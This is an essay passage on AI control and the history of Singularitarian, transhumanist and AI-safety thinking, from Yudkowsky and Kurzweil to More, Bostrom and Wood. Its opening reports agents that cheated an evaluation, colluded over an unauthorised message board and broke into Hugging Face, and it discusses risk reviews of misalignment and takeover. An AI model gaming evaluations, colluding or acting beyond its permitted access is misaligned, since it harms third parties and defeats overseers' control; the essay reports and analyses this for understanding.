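The best evidence on control of AI systems themselves comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated in August with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

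The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, then worked together for days to get the cheating accepted. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish summary of the findings, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined the attack.

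In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's panel, calls the summer's security incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. In the United Nations announcement, he says that three conditions researchers had long warned about came together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it.

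The panel's conclusions are more cautious. Its immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which they know how to fix. It is more concerned that present training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. In an earlier report, which Rudaw covered in July, the panel found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow their instructions.

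OpenAI failed to direct its agents or keep them within their limits, but people eventually stopped them. This was a temporary loss of control by the panel's definition, but not by the stricter one, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The incident is strong evidence that developers cannot yet rely on large groups of agents to stay within bounds. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a far more capable group that was trying to stay in operation.

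Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that catastrophic harm from the company's models was unlikely. Among its reasons are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably contain lesser forms. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the intentions of developers or users.

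Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

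A machine too weak to escape control is in a sense under control, but only while it stays weak. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its assessment, that its models may have more hidden ability than it believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

METR examined one such ability in November, with much fuller access to Anthropic's private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns models that speed up AI research, which would drive the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

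## What Singularitarians want, and how their views on control have changed

Some of the first people who set out to cause an intelligence explosion did not think humans should stay in control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave the word "Singularitarian" its strict meaning, wrote in 1998 that he would side with the new minds against humanity if he had to choose. By 2025 he was calling for a worldwide halt to work toward an intelligence explosion. Others who call themselves Singularitarians expect to merge with the machines, or want to set rules for the machines before they exist.

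### From believing in a singularity to working for one

Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, coined "Singularitarian", which at first meant "one who believes the concept of a Singularity" (Wikipedia, 2011). Wikipedia dates the word to 1991, but the year is uncertain. When More (2001) updated a lexicon of the movement's vocabulary, he credited Plus with a different word from June 1991 but had no entry for "singularitarian", which he mentioned as an obvious term he had yet to add.

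Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who act. He asked Plus for ownership of the term and got it, according to its entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then gave it the strict meaning, under which a Singularitarian must both want greater-than-human intelligence and help to create it. The earlier definition had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, including people who only wrote articles predicting one. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, a guide for newcomers, says that a person can expect the singularity without being a Singularitarian.

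### What the principles asked of people

Yudkowsky listed nine principles and treated four of them as part of the definition of a Singularitarian. Those four concern the singularity itself, the work of bringing it about (Activism), the requirement that it be a natural event with a technological cause (Ultratechnology), and the people it is for (Globalism). The other five were opinions he thought most Singularitarians shared, and a person could reject one of them and still be a Singularitarian.

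Yudkowsky rated activism by degree: 25 per cent for helping when a chance arises, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them. He admitted that for many members, activism might for the time being mean waiting for something to do.

Globalism excludes people who want a singularity only for themselves. Yudkowsky imagined a woman who believes that the first person to upload their mind into a computer will win everything and leave the rest of humanity behind. She wants to be that person. Although she is working towards greater-than-human intelligence, he called her a posthumanist, not a Singularitarian. He compared her to someone who wants liberty only for himself, and who is therefore not a libertarian and could as easily support an autocracy.

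A Singularitarian's motives do not matter under Globalism. She may be "in it for the godhood" if she thinks godhood is open to everyone. She may even expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, provided she expects to die with the rest. The builders of a superintelligence can therefore satisfy Globalism without asking anyone's permission, as long as they share everyone else's fate.

Nonsuppression, one of the descriptive principles, opposes holding technology back. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would inevitably lead to a short global war, and he wanted AI to arrive first. Yet he publicly opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology, and said suppression was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, prepare the way for laws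 against AI, and lead technologists to sabotage one another, since each group fears some invention that another group loves. He also did not trust himself to know which technologies the future would need.

Like Vinge's argument from competition, the argument about rogue states does not count against a ban that binds every country. Yudkowsky favoured stopping the spread of dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons once they existed, and objected only to stopping their development.

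He also thought that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the singularity as fast as possible. He expected somebody to build either a superweapon or a superintelligence sooner or later, and thought a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Another reason for speed was that 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped a singularity would put an end to death. Worley described the aim as bringing the singularity about "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He thought the chances of disaster were high at the time, but saw little conflict between speed and safety, because he expected the same research to bring the singularity closer and make it safer.

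### Leaving the decision to a better mind

In Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, Yudkowsky warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether a singularity improves the species that causes it or takes that species apart for its atoms.

He assumed that moral questions have true answers, as questions of physics do. A smarter mind would be more likely to find these answers and better able to act on them, so creating one was the best thing a person could do. He saw no point in objections about how a superintelligence might do wrong, because it would think of any sound objection itself and change its plans. If it killed you, he believed, it would have reasons that you would accept if you were as intelligent.

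Yudkowsky advised engineers not to give an AI fixed goals, because the meaning of the words in them could change. An order to serve humans, for example, is useless if the machine comes to count robots as humans. He wrote that engineers should never try to control an AI except with truthful logic.

He saw that he might be wrong about morality. If it was arbitrary and depended on the observer, his plan could be suicidal. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he reconstructs how he had dealt with this kind of doubt in 1997. He reasoned that life might or might not have a meaning. If it had none, every action was worth zero, so only the possibility that it had one could affect his decision. In that case, since people had failed to find the meaning for 2,500 years, he concluded that we should build a superintelligence to find it.

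The arithmetic is correct, but the list of cases is incomplete. Things may matter a great deal to people without being truths that every intelligent mind discovers and obeys. A superintelligence with other goals could then destroy everything people value, and that loss does not cancel out. Suppose building the machine is worth +100 if all minds converge on the good and −100 if this machine does not care about it. The decision then depends on which is more likely, and the argument does not estimate that. Yudkowsky later found the same gap. He had assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to compel any mind is what people mean by "right". He had also reasoned from his own case. Because he had used his intelligence to work out his code of ethics, he concluded that superintelligence would imply "supermorality", as he recalls in another essay on Read the Sequences.

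Vinge had been wary in 1998 for a different reason. He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's contribution, and took this as a warning to examine it carefully. Yudkowsky had presented the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies have made both claims, though he added that the claims are sometimes true. Believing both discourages people from trying to steer or stop the event, because they expect it to go well and to happen whatever they do.

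Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He most feared a sudden takeoff during an arms race. If two states both believed that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently, they might take enormous risks in the final hours, and Vinge thought the result might be extinction.

### Giving the machine its aims in advance

By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about "Friendly AI", meaning AI that its designers have made safe and beneficial to people, but he still wanted to build it quickly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also on Read the Sequences, he dates his real change of mind to late 2002, when he saw that his 1997 designs would have killed him and everyone else, and knew he had to stop.

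Until then he had thought that a careful project had to hurry, because if it slowed down, a careless one would win the race. He now saw that the best available project could win and still kill everyone if its builders did not understand what they were building, and that a good argument for taking the risk would not make the machine any safer.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set out what a Friendly AI should aim at. In its simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

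Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out such a volition for the whole of humanity, roughly as follows:

1. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also wishes to be free of hatred, the AI leaves out the murder.
2. It predicts how people would change one another's views as they grew up together, because nobody forms values alone.
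3. It looks for wishes on which people would strongly agree. This is not a majority vote. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.
4. It uses these wishes to decide what should happen next, which may include rewriting itself, replacing itself with something else or shutting down.

In an early version of the scheme, it took less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If our distant future selves greatly valued cheesecake for reasons we could not follow, that would not justify filling the world with cheesecake, but it might justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about fixing such rules at the start, because they might make the first version too hard to replace. He also wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut down, instead of guessing,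 if people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict.

He preferred this method to a list of moral rules because the people writing it may be wrong. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so ten commandments would leave most of them out. Moral views also change, and a list written in 1800 might have preserved slavery. To test his own fairness, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to rely on their present beliefs and to include everyone in the calculation. They would want him to do the same, so he followed that advice.

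One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". This is an unusual kind of control, because the AI would follow people's predicted wishes even where these conflicted with their present ones. Yudkowsky thought it wrong for one person to treat another this way. He wrote that if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people predict badly and have a strong tendency to meddle. He believed a machine needed different precautions. He also expected the gap between predicted and present wishes to close as people grew wiser, until they could simply vote. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he noted that people are happier when they steer their own lives, and he imagined a good superintelligence leaving them room to do so.

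But people would have few ways to correct a mistake in the scheme itself. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine started and answer only yes or no. After that, the safeguards would be inside the machine. "If we scream, the rules change," he wrote, but that is true only if engineers have built the machine correctly. A machine with the wrong aims might ignore people's objections.

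He knew that the designers would find it harder to install the aim in a mind that rewrites its own code, and to keep it there, than to choose it. An AI that learned to make people smile, for instance, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

### From building to halting

Yudkowsky came to doubt that anyone would solve this problem in time, but for years he had little hope that laws could help. In the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long when computers were already everywhere.

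His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed as well. The early Singularitarian movement grew up around it when it was called the Singularity Institute. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists now expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that building superhuman AI would by default lead to people losing control of it. Wikiwand's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* outlines their reasoning, which uses the same asymmetry between moves and outcomes as Yudkowsky's earlier Deep Blue example. They cannot say exactly how a machine that is better at everything would defeat people, but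 they expect it to win. They argue that even without hating people, it would want the resources they need to live.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want every country to stop large-scale development of general AI. They might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. MIRI has published a draft treaty in the book's online resources. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

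This overturns the principle of Nonsuppression, because his view of what a superintelligence would do has changed. In 2000 he expected it to have a conscience, so he thought delaying it would only let more people die. Now that he expects it to kill everyone, he thinks delay would save lives. The argument about rivals changes too, because a country that expects a superintelligence to kill its builder along with everyone else has a reason to stop building one and to make sure that others stop. But such a treaty would hold only if the main rivals shared that expectation or could force the others to comply.

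Critics doubt that the book has established it. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to align an AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters because weaker systems could give people warning or help them with the problem. In an article for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that OpenAI's agents broke loose that summer, which shows that a warning can come early.

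Some still have the old confidence. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (Mindplex, 2025), a very critical review of the book, states the opposing view in its title. Yudkowsky himself still hopes for minds greater than today's. In a 2023 interview he said that researchers would not learn to align AI within a few years, and that he hoped people could use a pause to raise human intelligence.

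### Kurzweil and the plan to merge

Kurzweil expects people to become part of the superintelligence, so he does not see control mainly as a contest between people and machines. He also uses the word "Singularitarian" more loosely. *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and Wikipedia quotes his definition of the term as someone "who understands the Singularity" and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. This definition does not require a person to work towards a singularity or to want one.

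In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) enthusiastically describes a world in which people can live as long as they choose, and says the arrival of that world is, in essence, the Singularity. He thinks most people fail to see it coming because they do not allow for exponential progress.

For about twenty years, Ray Kurzweil has predicted that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. He repeats both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024). He also predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will connect the outer layer of the brain to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence millions of times.

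Even if merging with machines would keep people in control, Kurzweil's own timetable has machines matching people in 2029, before the connection to the brain arrives and gradually spreads. For some years, people who had not yet merged would have to control machines at least as intelligent as themselves. They would need another method for that period, such as the advance steering that Yudkowsky tried to work out.

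### Wood, Altman and the word today

David Wood, the British futurist behind Transpolitica, calls himself a singularitarian on his business card and hopes that many more people will do the same. He uses the word in another sense, for a set of beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) presented in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. Wood describes AGI as AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. He thinks that it is possible, could arrive within a few decades and would fundamentally change human existence. He also thinks that people would find it very hard to control, and that the results could be dreadful or wonderful.

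Wood rejects Yudkowsky's 1998 faith in smarter minds. Intelligent people are not reliably good, as politics, crime and business show. A machine might sincerely reach an ethical conclusion that people would find appalling, and treat them the way builders treat an ant colony on a construction site. Even if an ideal AGI would protect people, the one that engineers build may have defects. Its makers might also prevent it from refusing harmful orders, perhaps as a precaution against hackers.

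Wood concludes that people must act before AGI exists, and he proposes a set of "Singularity Principles" to guide its development. He thinks the *Terminator* films, in which human fighters defeat a hostile AI after it has taken over, give viewers a false hope, like that of chimpanzees planning to replace humans as the dominant species. He roughly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how hard AGI would be to control, but he puts more weight on the chance that a well-designed AGI would be hugely beneficial.

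The heads of AI companies use the word "singularity" more casually. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected the change to feel manageable as it happened, with each new wonder soon becoming routine. The metaphor fits this expectation, since someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, but it also implies that there is no way back. Altman still thought people had important choices to make. He wanted researchers first to solve the alignment problem, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country held too much of it.

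Altman's singularity keeps little of what Vinge meant by the term. No opaque wall blocks prediction, and Altman forecast specific advances for 2026 and 2027. The fast but continuous change he describes is closer to More's Surge. Elon Musk, then head of the AI company xAI, went further in January 2026, declaring on social media that "we have entered the Singularity". People still ran the leading AI companies, so he can hardly have meant the end of the human era that Vinge predicted.

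Yudkowsky's strict definition now fits Altman better than Yudkowsky himself. Altman considers superintelligence desirable, runs a company trying to build it, and wants it spread widely, in line with Globalism. Kurzweil also qualifies, since he welcomes greater-than-human intelligence and joined Google in 2012 to work on AI. Wood is harder to place. He hopes for a good outcome and works on safeguards, but someone could accept every belief in his stance and still campaign to ban AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to doing this. They are singularitarians by Wood's definition but not by Yudkowsky's, because they work to prevent the most likely route to greater-than-human intelligence. Under the *Principles*, a Singularitarian may favour just one kind of singularity, so Yudkowsky could claim the name through his hopes for enhanced humans, although his main work is now to stop AI.

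### Whether the movement is a religion

Critics have long said that Singularitarians belong to a religion without admitting it. According to Wikipedia, Horgan called the singularity a religious vision, not a scientific one. Others mock it as "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven.

Singularitarian hopes do resemble religious ones. Worley told newcomers that Singularitarians expected general enlightenment, an end to suffering and life without a fixed limit, all within about thirty years. Yudkowsky named one of his principles Apotheosis, which means becoming a god, and in 1998 he used "Techno-Rapture" as another name for the final stage of the singularity. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes places such hopes in a long history, describing transhumanism as a modern expression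 of an ancient wish to transform human life. Before the Enlightenment, he writes, people expressed this wish only through religious hopes for a new age, magical medicine and spiritual practices.

Singularitarians answer that the means are different. An earlier version of the Alignment Forum's entry points out that they have no authoritarian dogma or definitive text and need not hold mystical beliefs. No one is penalized for not believing or given an extra reward for believing. Globalism supports this last point, since a singularity that happens to everyone is unlike a rapture that takes only the faithful. Under the principle of Ultratechnology, Yudkowsky asked people who equated the singularity with Armageddon to keep the two terms separate, and to call themselves "Armageddonists" if they wanted Armageddon. Kurzweil says he bases his predictions on data about the growth of computing.

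A shared wish for an outcome is a reason to check the arguments for it more carefully, but it does not make the prediction false. People wanted to fly long before they understood how, and that desire was not evidence against aeroplanes. Vinge admitted in 1998 that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and he thought any thinker who denied such a bias was deceiving himself.

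Unlike most prophecies, some of the movement's claims can also be proven wrong. Worley wrote that if no singularity had occurred by 2030, most Singularitarians would conclude that a disaster had probably prevented it. If 2031 begins with neither a singularity nor such a disaster, they will have been wrong. Yudkowsky publicly abandoned his central belief about superintelligence because he found a flaw in his argument for it.

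The charge is strongest against the belief he abandoned. In 1998 he asked people to trust a mind whose reasons they could not understand, and his answer to every objection was that the superintelligence would already have thought of it. Anders Sandberg warned against this attitude at the time. He said that people who treat the singularity as destiny stop asking what lies beyond it and come to feel helpless about something they might still influence.

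## Transhumanists who want enhancement without a singularity

Other transhumanists share Sandberg's worry that belief in a singularity makes people passive. They want longer lives and more capable minds, and many of them expect machines to surpass human intelligence. But they want people to choose these changes and steer them as they happen, which a singularity could make impossible. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, described this aim in his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil. He said he had stopped believing in psychic powers and religion as he learned more science, and had concluded that people could rise above their limits only through "science and technology steered by human values".

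### Choosing one's own transformation

Self-direction, the commitment that people should choose and steer their own transformation, had a narrower meaning when More first wrote about it. More (1996) told the Extropians' email list that "self-ownership" would replace "spontaneous order" in his Extropian Principles, the movement's founding statement. Self-ownership had six parts, including free trade, personal responsibility and respect for others. The last was self-direction, by which he meant having clear goals and the discipline to achieve them. Two years later a list member objected that ownership is a political idea, and More considered calling the principle "personal autonomy". In version 3.0 of the document, self-direction is a separate principle, one of seven.

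More also renamed his principle of "dynamic optimism" to "practical optimism" in version 3.0. More (1998) explained that he had chosen "dynamic" as the opposite of "passive", to exclude "a sit-back-and-wait kind of optimism". One list member complained that he always had to explain the name, and More suggested the new one. The Extropians were debating Vinge's singularity on the same list that week.

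More's *Hyperagency and Hope* (2009) described the central aim of transhumanism as overcoming "unchosen" natural limits on lifespan, thought and emotion. If a limit is objectionable partly because nobody chose it, a transformation that machines impose on people is objectionable for the same reason, even if it leaves them healthier and more intelligent.

Bostrom wrote a similar commitment into two of the movement's reference texts. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) defines autonomy as people's ability and right "to plan and choose their own lives", which includes the choice to remain unenhanced. "Transhumanist Values" (Bostrom, 2005) argues that nobody should impose a single standard of improvement on everyone, and cites eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as reasons to distrust central plans for making better people. In his view, society may restrict an enhancement that substantially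 affects others, but other people's disgust is not normally a good enough reason. The Transhumanist Declaration, first issued by an international group in 1998, also combines support for wide personal choice with warnings about dangerous technologies.

Bostrom also cares who gets to become posthuman, which means having abilities far beyond those of any present human. He imagines a choice between keeping the world's population and painlessly killing everyone to make room for six billion new people very like them. He thinks we should strongly resist the replacement, because it would kill six billion people against their will. For similar reasons, he wants people alive now to have the chance to become posthuman rather than be replaced by posthumans. His view excludes an outcome Yudkowsky was willing to accept in 1998, in which a better mind takes humanity apart.

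To explain why a human should want what a posthuman values, Bostrom uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, under which something is valuable to you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman ways of living may therefore already be valuable to us, although we cannot yet appreciate them. Lewis's standard resembles the volition that Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should calculate. But Bostrom suggests that people discover what is valuable to them through "careful, incremental exploration" in which they try enhancements and learn from one another's experiences.

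Careful exploration takes time, but Bostrom also gives a reason to hurry. Like Yudkowsky, he points to the 150,000 people who die every day, before the technologies he hopes for can reach them. Still, he calls global security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project, because human extinction would end it. Anyone who accepts this ranking has a reason to delay a dangerous technology even if many people die during the delay. In the FAQ, Bostrom recommends slowing down harmful technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that they arrive in a different order. He includes superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction, and also fears a superintelligence that serves only its makers.

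*What is Transhumanism?*, the current version of Humanity+'s FAQ, takes no position on whether a singularity will happen. Humanity+, which grew out of the World Transhumanist Association, reports there that transhumanists "differ widely" in the probability they give to Vinge's scenario, and that almost all who expect it think it will come this century. Like Bostrom in 1998, the FAQ separates the claim that change will be abrupt from the claim that it will be unpredictable.

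Transhumanists can disagree about the singularity and still belong to one movement because their project does not depend on whether it happens. Humanity+ says that the project can partly succeed, since people can cure many diseases even if they cannot cure all of them. A treatment that added ten healthy years to life would be progress even if machines never became more intelligent than humans.

### Max More's three singularities

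When Kurzweil asked him to define the singularity, More gave three definitions:

1. **A prediction wall.** Change becomes so fast and deep that people can say nothing useful about what lies beyond a certain horizon.
2. **An AI takeover of progress.** Superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves people behind. They have no guaranteed place in this future, though in happier versions the machines raise them to their own level by uploading their minds. More named this version after Moravec.
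3. **A Surge.** Progress carries people quickly but continuously from the human condition to a posthuman one, at a rate that never comes near infinity.

More expected a Surge. He thought superintelligence would probably emerge from large networks of computers and their users, or from ever closer links between people and computers, with biological enhancement helping in the early stages. These routes include people from the start, but he granted that a single runaway AI was also "entirely possible".

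In a Surge, people could become posthuman in stages, and some could be further along than others. Max More thought it fairly likely that people would gain very long lifespans before they became superintelligent. A healthy person of 150 might still have an ordinary human mind.

More called this a singularity because it would be brief by historical standards and its result would be largely or completely incomprehensible "to humans as we are today". A Surge therefore does not make the distant future predictable. Its advantage is that people who change in stages may understand each stage from the one before. Similarly, a child of ten cannot foresee what she will care about at forty, but she makes many of the choices that lead there. People who decline enhancement would not have this advantage, so a Surge could look to them much like a prediction wall.

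On More's principles, the Surge is better than an AI takeover because people take part in it and can influence where it leads, not because it would be slow. He expected habits and organisations to delay the transition, but he told Kurzweil that he strongly hoped he was wrong, because faster progress would conquer ageing and death sooner. He did not think the Surge was inevitable, since it would require hard work, wisdom and luck, and a biological war could prevent it.

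### Waiting to be saved

More feared that many otherwise rational people would come to see the singularity as a form of salvation that made personal responsibility unnecessary. He called them "Passive Singularitarians". He thought the temptation was greatest for people who expected the singularity on a particular date as the inevitable result of other people's work. He disliked Vinge's description of all previous rules being thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye", because it came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

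Max More already saw this passivity in advocates of longer life who neglected exercise and diet because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. Their behaviour is a mistake even if a cure is coming, because nobody knows when it will arrive and a healthy person is more likely to live to see it.

Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity. He wrote that technology could go badly wrong as it surged forward, so people had to keep their "eye on the ethical ball". But he defended the longing for salvation and suggested that people might have it in order to anticipate the singularity. More asked who could have given it to them for that purpose, since nobody designed them. Kurzweil answered that a wish to transcend limits is a useful survival tool for a species that can extend its own abilities. That usefulness could explain why the wish evolved. But evolution selects for what helped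 past generations and cannot prepare a species for a particular future event, so the longing is not evidence that a singularity will come.

They also disagreed about whether technological progress is inevitable. Kurzweil thought it essentially impossible to halt because it finds ways around obstacles. For example, he opposed restrictions on therapeutic cloning but thought they had sped up the search for other ways to make replacement tissue. More agreed that opponents were unlikely to stop progress worldwide, but insisted that this made it highly likely, not inevitable. He added that even a temporary, local halt can kill people, such as patients who die because religious conservatives have blocked stem-cell research, and Kurzweil strongly agreed.

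The distinction also affects what people are responsible for. If progress will continue whatever anyone does, people can be responsible only for the form it takes, whereas on More's view they are also responsible for whether it continues.

Kurzweil objected to More's phrase "the remaining human future" because it suggested that people were about to lose something profound. He preferred "post biological" to "post human". The new intelligence would come from human designs and from studying the human brain, so he thought the world after the singularity could still be human and "infused with (our better) human values", but he said people needed to strive for this. That effort matters because a machine modelled on the human brain could inherit our abilities without our better values, or inherit our worse ones.

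### Keeping acceleration and avoiding an explosion

In 2025, More published two essays in a series on the singularity, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August. In the first, he returns to his argument that economies, organisations and habits slow the effects of new technology. In the second, he distinguishes accelerating change from an intelligence explosion and from a prediction horizon, and asks whether people can act to keep the acceleration while avoiding both the explosion and the horizon.

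In 2002 More saw the brakes as a nuisance and hoped they would prove weak, but someone who wants to avoid an intelligence explosion has a reason to keep some of them.

Technological progress can, in principle, accelerate without an intelligence explosion. Better tools can speed up research while people still do an essential part of it, which limits how fast it can go. But a company could overtake its rivals by automating that part too, so all of them would have to agree to keep people involved. It is harder to avoid a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people can't forecast reliably, though some prediction beyond it may still be possible.

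A reader of the second essay doubted that there was any acceleration. By this reader's figures, US productivity grew 110 per cent from 1950 to 1985 but only 79 per cent from 1985 to 2020. A reply, apparently by More, conceded that recent decades give little support to a smooth exponential and that AI had not yet visibly raised economic growth, but added that many enthusiasts expect the singularity to break the trend.

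The reader also claimed that, for any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, growth was faster in the earlier one. The reader's own figures contradict this, because they imply growth of little more than 1 per cent a year from 1985 to 1990 and more than 2 per cent a year from 1990 to 2005. Growth must have sped up at some point. The figures do support the weaker claim that productivity has not risen exponentially with computing power.

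Max More is now more cautious about how soon these changes will come. Giulio Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. Prisco, a fellow Extropian who once found the movement's timetables unrealistic, has become more optimistic because of AI.

Although More wants people to steer technology, he opposes rules that block an innovation until somebody proves it safe. In a 2023 article on AI risk, he argued that such rules prevent people from learning by trial and error. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that trial and error works when a failure causes only local harm, but not when it could ruin everyone. Bostrom's FAQ supports Wood on this point. People have long experience of recovering from limited disasters but could not recover from extinction and learn from it.

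More and Wood also calculate the risk differently. More used a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and unique, and multiplied their probabilities. If each has a probability of 50 per cent, the product is 0.4 per cent, but at 90 per cent each it is 43 per cent. Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so their probabilities should be added. If four independent ways each have a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one happens is almost 19 per cent.

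Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if a catastrophe requires every condition, and if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The list fails the first test because it requires the AI to be unique, and a thousand similar systems could do as much damage as one. Wood is therefore right about the form of the calculation, but his method does not show that the risk is high. The risk depends on the probability of each way AI could fail, which neither method provides.

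### Hughes, Cascio and Naam

The sociologist James Hughes accepts the right to use technology to transcend the body's limits, but does not think legal freedom is enough. According to Humanity+, his "democratic transhumanism" extends democratic concerns into economic and cultural life to protect equality, solidarity and participation. This differs from More's early emphasis on individuals and free markets. Hughes's approach still has supporters. London Futurists planned a two-day event called "The Technoprogressive Opportunity" for September 2026 with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Hughes has long worked.

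Hughes's concern shows a limit of self-direction, because people can each control their own enhancement without controlling the result for society. Bostrom's FAQ distinguishes enhancements that are good in themselves, such as better health, from those that only help a person compete, such as added height. If everyone pays to become five centimetres taller, nobody gains an advantage from the expense. To keep enhancement from widening inequality, the FAQ suggests progressive taxation and public funding for genetic enhancements, both of which require collective decisions.

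The futurist Jamais Cascio accepts that technology may change life profoundly, but objects that the singularity story hides the human choices behind the change. He also doubts that people living through a singularity would notice it. In a passage that Gareth John quotes in a 2016 essay, Cascio argues that even the most disruptive changes reach people at different times, and that "late followers learn from the dilemmas" of those who went first. John agrees, and thinks Kurzweil sometimes underestimates the role of the machines' builders, with all their prejudices and conflicting aims.

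Cascio's argument works only if a technology's problems appear before most people have adopted it. If an implant causes harm after five years but everyone who wants one gets it within two, no late adopters are left to learn from the first users. Uneven adoption therefore protects people least when change is fast, which is what singularity theorists expect.

Ramez Naam, a novelist whose 2005 book *More Than Human* defends biological enhancement, accepts more of the case for a singularity than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, he said he was certain that people could in principle create minds more intelligent than their own, by designing AI or by uploading human minds. He and Dvorsky disagree mainly about how hard and how dangerous this would be.

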